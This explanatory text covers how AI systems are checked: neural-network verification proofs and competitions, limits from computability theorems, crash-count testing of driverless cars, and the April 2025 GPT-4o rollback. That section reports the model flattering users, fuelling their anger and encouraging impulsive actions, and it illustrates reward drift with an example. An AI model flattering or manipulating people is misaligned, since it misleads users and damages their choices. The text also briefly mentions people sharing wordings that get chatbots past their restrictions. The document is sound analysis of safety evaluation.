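| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if vertical separation is large | Violated by 1 network | 11.1 hours |
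| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | No answer for 1 network | Timed out |

The best of five existing general-purpose tools answered three of eight simpler questions about two of the networks, with four hours allowed for each question. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

The same paper proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. The problem is to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the network, but finding one may be hard. The proof turns a standard kind of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this condition becomes

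1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 0 when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and 1 in the other seven cases. If the network adds up n such conditions, its output is n only when all of them hold. A fast method for checking every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The result is about the hardest networks, though, and says little about how long a typical one will take.

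### Bounds and branches

Today's best tools rely on *bound propagation*. Instead of giving each unit a fixed maximum, they limit it with a straight line. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units of the small network gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

This is the true limit, and finding it required no splitting. The x terms cancel because both lines depend on the same x, a connection that the fixed maximums did not capture.

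In a larger network, the tool carries such lines from layer to layer and gets limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. Each line leaves a small gap between it and the real ReLU, and over many layers these gaps can make the limits too loose to prove anything. The tool then uses *branch and bound*, which splits the problem on the sign of one unit's input, calculates tighter limits for both cases, and splits again where necessary.

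The tool avoids checking most of the 2³⁰⁰ patterns individually in two ways. If the limits show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative, the tool doesn't have to split on that unit. And if the property holds after the tool has fixed the signs of ten units, that one calculation covers all 2²⁹⁰ patterns of the others.

Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex took about ten days of computing on 171 questions and left five unanswered. In the 2026 edition of an annual competition for verification tools, three tools each answered all 186 questions in the current set within a limit of 116 seconds per question, or six hours in total. Some of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

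### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), compared 13 tools. Eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branching and answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition.

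The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the range of inputs also matters, and some of the VGG-16 questions allowed only one pixel to change.

Many of the questions are about *robustness*. For a picture that the network labels correctly, the tool has to prove that no small change to the pixels can alter the label. Others are about whether a power-grid network keeps close to safe limits, or whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. Robustness is popular partly because people can define it without defining what a cat looks like. For the same reason, proving it doesn't show that the network will recognise a cat in a new picture.

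Networks that are easier to prove robust also tend to be less accurate. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of a standard set of small test pictures correctly. One network in the competition, trained for robustness, labelled 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps labelled 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35.5%.

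The tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer from the winner and 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the tool in fourth place. When a tool reports that a property fails, it has to supply a counterexample that anyone can run. When it reports that a property holds, it usually gives no proof that a separate program could check, the way Rocq checked the xv6 proof. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second and which two researchers built in two months, with Claude writing the code.

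### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has only about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first gives 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order in which a chip adds the terms.

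Rounding can break a property that exact arithmetic guarantees. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use:

f(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, increasing x never lowers f(x). In 32-bit arithmetic, f(15) is 0.9375 but f(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. The error is tiny, but a proof that f never decreases would not hold for the actual program. The old bug in binary search came from a similar mismatch between mathematical integers and computer integers.

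General tools for checking software do take rounding into account, so Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 small C programs. The programs ranged from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights, and their correct answers were known in advance. On average, the tools got 11% right and 3% wrong, and gave no answer for the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

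Engineers therefore have fast tools that mostly ignore rounding and slow ones that account for it. One workaround is to prove a property with a margin larger than the rounding error. If the score for "clear of conflict" is always at least 1 point above the lowest score, and rounding can never change a score by more than 0.01, the property also holds for the real program. Engineers still have to prove that limit on rounding for the particular chip and software the aircraft will use. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic itself, and Katz and colleagues said they could not fully guarantee its answers.

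### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities do not usually require a formal proof. They approve aircraft software mainly through the DO-178C standard, which the American, European and Canadian authorities all use, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). The standard covers development from planning to testing. Two of its main kinds of evidence lose most of their value when the software is a neural network.

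*Traceability* requires developers to link every line of code to a requirement, and every requirement to the code that implements it. These links show that no requirement has been missed and that all the code has a purpose. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) points out that this process doesn't work for neural networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and nobody can identify which ones stop it from advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead.

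The other is *structural coverage*, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. For the most critical software, tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If hand-written code has a special rule for intruders approaching from the left and no test uses it, the coverage report will show the gap. The code for a neural network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and apply ReLU, and a handful of tests will run all of it, even if the weights are random numbers.

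Developers could instead check whether each unit has been both on and off during testing. That too might take only a few tests, and would leave nearly all of the 2³⁰⁰ patterns untested.

A report from a project by EASA, the European aviation safety agency, and the company Daedalean describes the link between a network's requirements and its implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The uncertainty is about whether training has produced weights that meet the requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which quotes the report, takes the phrase to mean that a network may respond differently to the same input, but ACAS Xu's networks always give the same advice for the same input.

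EASA and Daedalean proposed checking the data, the training and the finished network separately. Developers should know where all the data came from and show that it covers the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Training should give similar results when repeated, and the finished network should meet its performance targets. EASA calls this *learning assurance* and published its first proposed rules based on it in November 2025. G-34, a committee of the engineering body SAE, has been drafting an industry standard with its European counterpart. Under that standard, developers would similarly define the conditions of use, trace requirements to the data and the trained model, and check that the software on the aircraft reproduces that model.

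This evidence gives reason to expect good performance in conditions like those in the data, but it can't show that a system will never give bad advice. A proof can show this within its limits, and ACAS Xu could have both the evidence and a proof.

### Why the method stops short of language models

The largest version of Llama 3.1 has about 2,900 times as many weights as VGG-16. Its layers also multiply variable quantities together, which makes it harder to find tight limits than for ReLU units. The competition included some networks of this type, called transformers, but those in its main transformer robustness test had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. Daggitt and colleagues say automatic tools can verify networks with up to millions of units. Proof assistants such as Rocq, without these tools, have been used to verify networks with only a few hundred.

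Better tools and faster chips may narrow the gap, and another line of research shortens proofs by using an explanation of how the network works. But people would still need to specify a property to prove. This was unusually easy for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, it has only five possible outputs, and the original table already showed what good advice looks like. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful or a true answer from a chatbot.

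In one set of questions in the 2026 competition, the aim was to prove that a small network would always recognise certain kinds of message, such as someone asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model first turned each message into a list of 30 numbers. Researchers then reworded the message in various ways and drew the smallest box containing the numbers for all the versions. The tools had to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

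Such a proof is exact, but it covers only what happens after the language model has turned words into numbers. A rewording that the researchers did not think of may produce numbers outside the box that the proof covers. The tools check a network with 128 hidden units, and the much larger language model that supplies its inputs remains unverified.

### Do mathematical theorems rule it out?

Some recent papers argue that better tools will never be enough, because verifying advanced AI is mathematically impossible. Their theorems rest on well-established results, but their conclusions depend on what they assume a verifier has to do.

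The most general of these results is *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever deletes a user's files. For any program Q that never deletes files, we could write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files only if Q finishes, so the checker could also tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

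Rice's theorem applies to hand-written programs as much as to trained ones, yet researchers proved the seL4 kernel correct. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but they had to verify only one, which they had designed to be easy to reason about and could change when a proof failed. A practical checker can also return "don't know", while the theorem covers only checkers that must always return a correct yes or no.

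In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system, but focuses mainly on AI that rewrites itself. The paper proves that no algorithm can always predict whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. This too is a claim about every possible system. Developers could require a new proof before each change and reject any change without one, much as the xv6 researchers updated their proof when the code changed. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality. They would block some safe changes, but the theorem doesn't show how many useful ones would be lost.

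Agarwal (2026) concedes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that today's language models fall outside Rice's theorem because they have limited memory and precision. For these models, the paper relies on the NP-completeness result from *Reluplex*. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no method can be fast, always correct and able to approve every safe network. Engineers can do without the last property, because a tool that sometimes fails to approve a safe network is still useful if its approvals are reliable. The networks that matter may also not be among the hardest to verify.

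Agarwal's other theorem concerns evidence from a limited number of tests. In the paper's example, a system outputs 1 whenever its input is above some threshold, and it counts as safe if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who tries none of those inputs can't tell the safe system from the unsafe one. Someone who can look inside the system can read the threshold directly. The proof assumes that a fast checker uses only a system's outputs. That fits a customer testing a company's chatbot, but bound propagation also uses the weights. In the small network, it proved y ≤ 1 for infinitely many values of x without testing any of them.

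Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but that to teach a system to be safe they would need examples that cover all those rules. Yao concludes that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the usual engineering sense.

Yao requires a complete list of rules, but a partial list may be useful. Dijkstra distinguished "exact" from "complete", and the rule about an intruder straight ahead is exact. Researchers proved it without listing everything a good collision-avoidance system should do. Yao also requires a guarantee for every possible input, which is reasonable for a system that could cause a catastrophe but excessive for a spam filter. Yao's argument is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, because the missing rules may be the ones that matter most.

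Agarwal and Gumbau Mezquita both show that verification could be hard even when someone has already defined safe behaviour mathematically. In practice, developers of language models get stuck trying to write that definition.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to build powerful AI around formal proofs. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems were the only way to keep very capable AI under control. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader programme called *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces checkable evidence that the AI will meet the specification in that model.

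The AI could remain a network that nobody understands. For example, it might propose a plan for running a power grid, and the verifier would approve the plan only if there were a proof that no line would overload. Finding the plan could be very difficult, but the proof would need to cover only the plan and the grid.

Critics object mainly to the model of the world. A proof is about symbols, and its conclusion applies to real objects only as far as the model is accurate. One proposed use is a machine for making DNA that comes with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. That proof would need a model that can predict what an unfamiliar virus does in a human body over months or years. In 2022, it was a major achievement when researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple bacterial cell. A model of misinformation would have to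 predict how people will understand and use a message, which may be harder still.

Even a good model needs accurate initial measurements. A customer who receives a proof about a machine, or about a chatbot on a remote server, still has to find out whether the system they are using is the one the proof describes.

Defenders reply that critics have picked the most ambitious version of the idea. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Neither requires simulating the human body. A rule against a fixed list of sequences is exact, and a hand-written program could enforce it, with a proof like seL4's. But this guarantee covers less, because a sequence that is not on the list could still be dangerous.

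Defenders also expect AI to do much of the verification work. Critics answered that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models, and that prediction has held up quite well. AI agents wrote the xv6 proof, but the researchers still had to find out where their model of the computer was wrong. Computers are far easier to model than bodies or societies, because people design them to follow exact rules.

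A guarantee is therefore most realistic where people can limit the AI's actions and describe its surroundings exactly. The car in *Vehicle* drives on a straight road in a limited crosswind, using a sensor with a known maximum error. A real car also has to avoid pedestrians, and nobody has exactly defined a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels.

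## Checking driverless cars by counting failures

Crashes are much easier to define than pedestrians. A company that can't prove its cars will detect everyone who steps into the road can still put the cars on the road, count their crashes and compare the total with that of human drivers. This method doesn't depend on how the software works, so it works equally well for hand-written code and for networks that nobody understands. It requires much more driving when the failures that matter are rare.

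### From written rules to trained networks

Driving software has to recognise what is around the car, predict how it will move, choose a path and steer. Neural networks took over recognition first, and for years programmers kept writing much of the code that decided what to do next. Tesla replaced that code in version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which drives while a person supervises. Tesla described the new version as a single network for city streets, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" (Electrek, *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*). Tesla did not switch highway driving to a network until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

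The line count comes from Tesla, and deleting code doesn't show that the replacement drives better. Stockfish's developers could settle that question for chess with 60,000 games. Observers of Tesla had rougher measures, such as how far a car goes before its driver has to step in to avoid danger. Tesla's chief, Elon Musk, praised a big improvement in this figure, but some of the older data came from highway driving under the hand-written code. The owner of the website that collected the data put the distance for city driving alone at 40 miles, up from 21.

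Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, also moved towards larger networks. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes early systems with separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, and calls them "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. This is one company's account, but the problem resembles the one IBM had with the later releases of OS/360.

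Waymo still rejects a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because engineers would struggle to find out how it makes decisions. Instead, a separate safety layer in the car checks every path the main system proposes and blocks any that would exceed a physical limit, break a traffic law, or risk a collision.

The company describes this layer as AI-based too, so it is not simply a hand-written program checking a trained one. The layer can prevent a collision only if some part of the system has recognised what is in the road.

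### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing on every mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a record of n miles without a failure would therefore have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians express this by saying, with 95% confidence, that

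p < 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. If a spam filter handles 1,000 legitimate messages without blocking any, its false positive rate is probably below 0.3%. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. A filter that never makes a mistake could produce the same record as one that blocks one legitimate message in every 2,000.

Testing for road deaths requires far more trials. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. With one death during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

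Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are probably no worse than the average driver. Measuring their death rate would take even longer. The uncertainty in a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of that count, so an estimate within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

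Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would show a rate below the human average. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show through test drives alone that their cars were safe enough, in terms of deaths and injuries, before selling them.

Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo now has about 3,000 cars driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to The Verge Today. At that rate, it can cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it drives these miles on public roads with paying passengers, so it gets the evidence only after exposing people to the risk.

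### Why testing is not enough for aircraft software

Makers of aircraft software face a much stricter target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

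Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed each bug they found and projected the improvement forward. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

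Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one in 10 billion. But programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving that they don't would again take an impractical amount of testing. The same doubt applies to Waymo's safety layer. If it tends to fail in the same situations as the main system, multiplying the two failure rates will make the combination look much safer than it is.

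This depends on how small the permitted failure rate is and how quickly testers can run trials, not on whether people wrote the software or trained it. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure at the target rate within 16 days. A flight-control system handles about ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than real operation.

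Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. This limit is one reason aviation authorities look so closely at how developers built the software.

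### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their record with that of people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, and counts crashes no matter who caused them.

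| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the standard formula for counts of rare events and assume that the human rate is known exactly. They cover only chance variation, so they would not reveal an unfair comparison.

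People often don't report crashes, while the law requires Waymo to report its own, which could make the comparison unfair. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

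The comparison group also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Insurance claims help show how much the old cars matter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because official mileage figures don't record the state of the driver.

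The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, had 4% more.

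The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes a reasonable person would have told the police about. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies, so their percentages depend on those judgements as well as on the driving.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

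The evidence is therefore strong for injuries but not for deaths. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to report them separately.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver or the other with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only software would cause.

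### Official investigations

Crash totals can hide a specific fault. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, began investigating Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses. This is illegal when a bus's red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo told Austin's school district that an update was in place, but the district then reported further violations. Waymo recalled its software that December.

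Passing a school bus hurts someone only if a child is in the way, so these incidents barely affect injury statistics. People could count the violations directly because the rule is exact.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old outside a school in Santa Monica, California. According to The Verge Today, the car was travelling at about 17 miles per hour when it braked, and Waymo said the car had slowed to about 6 by impact. The child reported only minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. The speeds alone don't show whether a careful person would have driven more slowly there.

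NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. The agency opens an investigation when it suspects a defect, before it has determined whether one exists.

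Nobody can repeat Waymo's comparison for these Teslas. A person is supposed to supervise the car at all times, so a crash rate would measure the driver and the software together. IIHS adds that no company except Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Without mileage figures, researchers can't turn a company's crash count into a crash rate.

### When a safety record applies to the future

Using a record of past miles to predict how cars will perform in the future requires extra assumptions. Lorenzo Strigini, a safety researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), says that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". For a driverless car, this means that the software stays the same, the roads and traffic stay similar, and nobody is looking for ways to make the car fail.

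Waymo keeps changing its software, and its published totals combine the miles of many versions. Strictly speaking, the count for each new version starts at zero. At 4 million miles a week and with a hypothetical release every six weeks, each version would drive 24 million miles before the next one replaced it.

Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars would have about 16 at their current rate. If an update doubled Waymo's injury rate, the company would probably notice within weeks. Serious crashes are harder to judge, since human drivers would have only about five. If the new version had none, the rule of three would put its rate at no more than 0.125 per million miles, about 40% below the human rate of 0.21. That is much weaker than the 95% reduction in the combined data. Six weeks of driving would provide almost no evidence about deaths, because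 human drivers would cause only about 0.26 on average.

A new version usually has a lot in common with the last one, so engineers can still use some of the older miles as evidence. How much they can use depends on what changed. If programmers edit separate code that chooses where to drop off passengers, the car's record at intersections still applies. Retraining a large network is different, because it can alter behaviour that nobody intended to change.

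Waymo tests each version before release, partly in a simulator where other traffic reacts to the car. It runs tens of billions of simulated miles and uses another AI system to look for bad driving in them. By the rule of three, 10 billion simulated miles without a death would put the death rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles. But that limit applies to simulated traffic, and the real rate could be higher if the simulator leaves out something that matters. Crash data from real roads provide a check on this process, since earlier versions tested this way turned out to have few injury crashes.

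There is also some evidence that the record carries over from one place to another. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 across its five areas. None of these places gets much snow, though, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see the restriction to mapped city roads as a limit on the data. Companies often update software to enter new places, and the old record is then a poorer guide to both the software and the roads because both have changed at once.

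The rule of three does not account for deliberate attacks, because it assumes that future trials resemble past ones. If an attacker finds an arrangement of stickers on a road sign that confuses a network, they can use it every day, even though ordinary driving might not produce it in a billion miles. An update may remove one weakness but create another, so failing to find weaknesses in the old version is limited evidence about the new one.

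### Applying this to language models

A general-purpose language model rarely meets all these conditions. The easiest to meet is that the software stays the same, because a company can download a model's weights and use them unchanged for years. Someone using a public chatbot usually can't keep the software the same, because the developer may replace the model or change the instructions it adds to each conversation.

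A chatbot's inputs are much harder to hold steady than a driverless car's. The car meets many of the same situations every day, while people can ask a chatbot about anything, and they give it different work as it improves. Its record on a million short questions about cooking provides little evidence about what the same model will do when asked to manage a company's servers for a week.

People also search for failures. They try thousands of wordings to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, and share the ones that work. A wording that never occurred in the developer's tests can then quickly become common.

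Failures can also be hard to count. A serious car crash leaves damage and a police report, but a false statement about a medicine may go unnoticed, and checking it may take an expert. The rule of three assumes that reviewers catch every error, and if they miss half of a model's errors, the failure rate they calculate will be half the true one.

Even without these problems, the number of users would matter. Suppose a developer checks 3 million conversations perfectly and finds no dangerous answer. The rate is probably below one in a million, but a service with a billion daily conversations could still give 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

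This method suits narrow jobs much better. A firm could use one fixed model to sort its invoices, check 3,000 results by hand and, if all were right, conclude that the error rate is probably below 0.1%. It would have to check again after changing the model, or if its suppliers began sending a different kind of invoice. The method works less well for spam filtering, which is just as narrow, because spammers keep looking for messages that will get through.

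## The GPT-4o rollback and the side effects of changing a trained model

An error count applies to one version of a system, and companies keep releasing new versions. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year. In April 2025 it had to withdraw an update three days after releasing it, because the model had started to flatter people.

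### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. This behaviour is usually called *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

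OpenAI updates a model by training it further, first on examples of ideal answers and then with several *reward signals* that score the model's own answers on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and trained it on fresher data.

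The update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, which include mathematics, coding and chat. Users also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, in which the company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests looked mainly for ways a malicious user could cause harm. Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release said that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody specifically reported flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. The company chose to go with its users' approval over its testers' unease and released the update.

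OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

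Measuring the flattery would not have taken much work once somebody had thought of counting flattering answers. Suppose that 5% of the old model's answers and 8% of the new model's were flattering. If graders read 1,000 answers from each, the difference of 3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it would probably be distinguishable from chance.

### How harmless changes can add up

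OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented scores shows how this could happen.

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the main signal makes up 80% of the total score, the honest answer scores 0.64 and the flattering answer 0.56. If one change to the training lowers that share to 70%, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.61 to 0.59. A second change of the same size would be just as harmless by itself. But both changes together lower the share to 60%. The flattering answer then scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.58, and training starts to make flattery more common. A team that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong with either.

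Willison compared OpenAI's second account to a good postmortem of a software outage. But engineers can often trace an outage to a particular line of code, while OpenAI could name only changes that "may have played a part" and gave no figures for how much each contributed. It could measure their effects by training a version with every combination of the changes, but three changes require eight versions and ten require 1,024. Other methods may take less compute. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

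### Entanglement in a model with two weights

A programmer can rewrite one Linux driver without disturbing the others because they connect only through agreed interfaces. A language model has no such boundaries between its behaviours, because the same weights help it write poems, write code and answer medical questions. This is called *entanglement*, which means that nobody can change one part of a system without affecting how the rest behaves.

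It can occur even in a model with two weights. Suppose a spam filter counts the suspicious words in the body of a message (x₁) and in the subject line (x₂), and training has produced the score

2x₁ + 3x₂

An engineer now improves the first counter so that it covers the subject line too, which means that it reports x₁ + x₂. If nobody retrains the filter, each suspicious word in the subject line adds 5 to the score instead of 3. Retraining corrects this by finding

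2(x₁ + x₂) + 1x₂

The second counter's weight has dropped from 3 to 1, although nobody touched that counter.

Here retraining restores the old scores exactly, but that is unusual. Suppose the engineer removes the first counter, and messages in the training data have on average two suspicious words in the body for every one in the subject line. Retraining then raises the weight on x₂ to about 7, because each suspicious word in the subject line now also stands in for two in the body. A message with two suspicious words in its subject line and a clean body used to score 6 and now scores 14. If the filter blocks everything above 10, it now blocks this message. In a hand-written filter with a separate rule for subject lines, removing the rule for the body would not have affected this message.

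Training a model on one example can also change its answers to others. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its output for the input (1, 1) should be higher by 1. Gradient descent can raise both weights by 0.5 to achieve this. The output for (1, 0) then also rises by 0.5, even if that input never appeared in the training data. The output for (1, −1) stays the same because the two increases cancel. In a large network, changes can cancel in far more ways, but developers don't choose which behaviours share weights. Training on a thumbs-up for a flattering comment about one person's poem may therefore affect what the model tells someone else about their medicine.

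### Technical debt in machine learning

Engineers knew about entanglement long before ChatGPT. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described it in a 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. (Technical debt is the later work that a quick solution creates.) Sculley's team summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applied this to training settings and the choice of data as well as to a model's inputs.

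They also described a problem with models that depend on one another. Suppose one team has a model that predicts which advertisements people will click, and a second team trains a small model to correct its predictions for another country. If the first team then fixes some of its model's errors, the second model will go on correcting errors that no longer exist, and the predictions for that country may get worse.

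In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues studied Microsoft teams that were building AI into their products. They found that AI components were harder to keep separate than ordinary software modules, because models could affect one another during training and tuning even when the teams meant to keep them apart.

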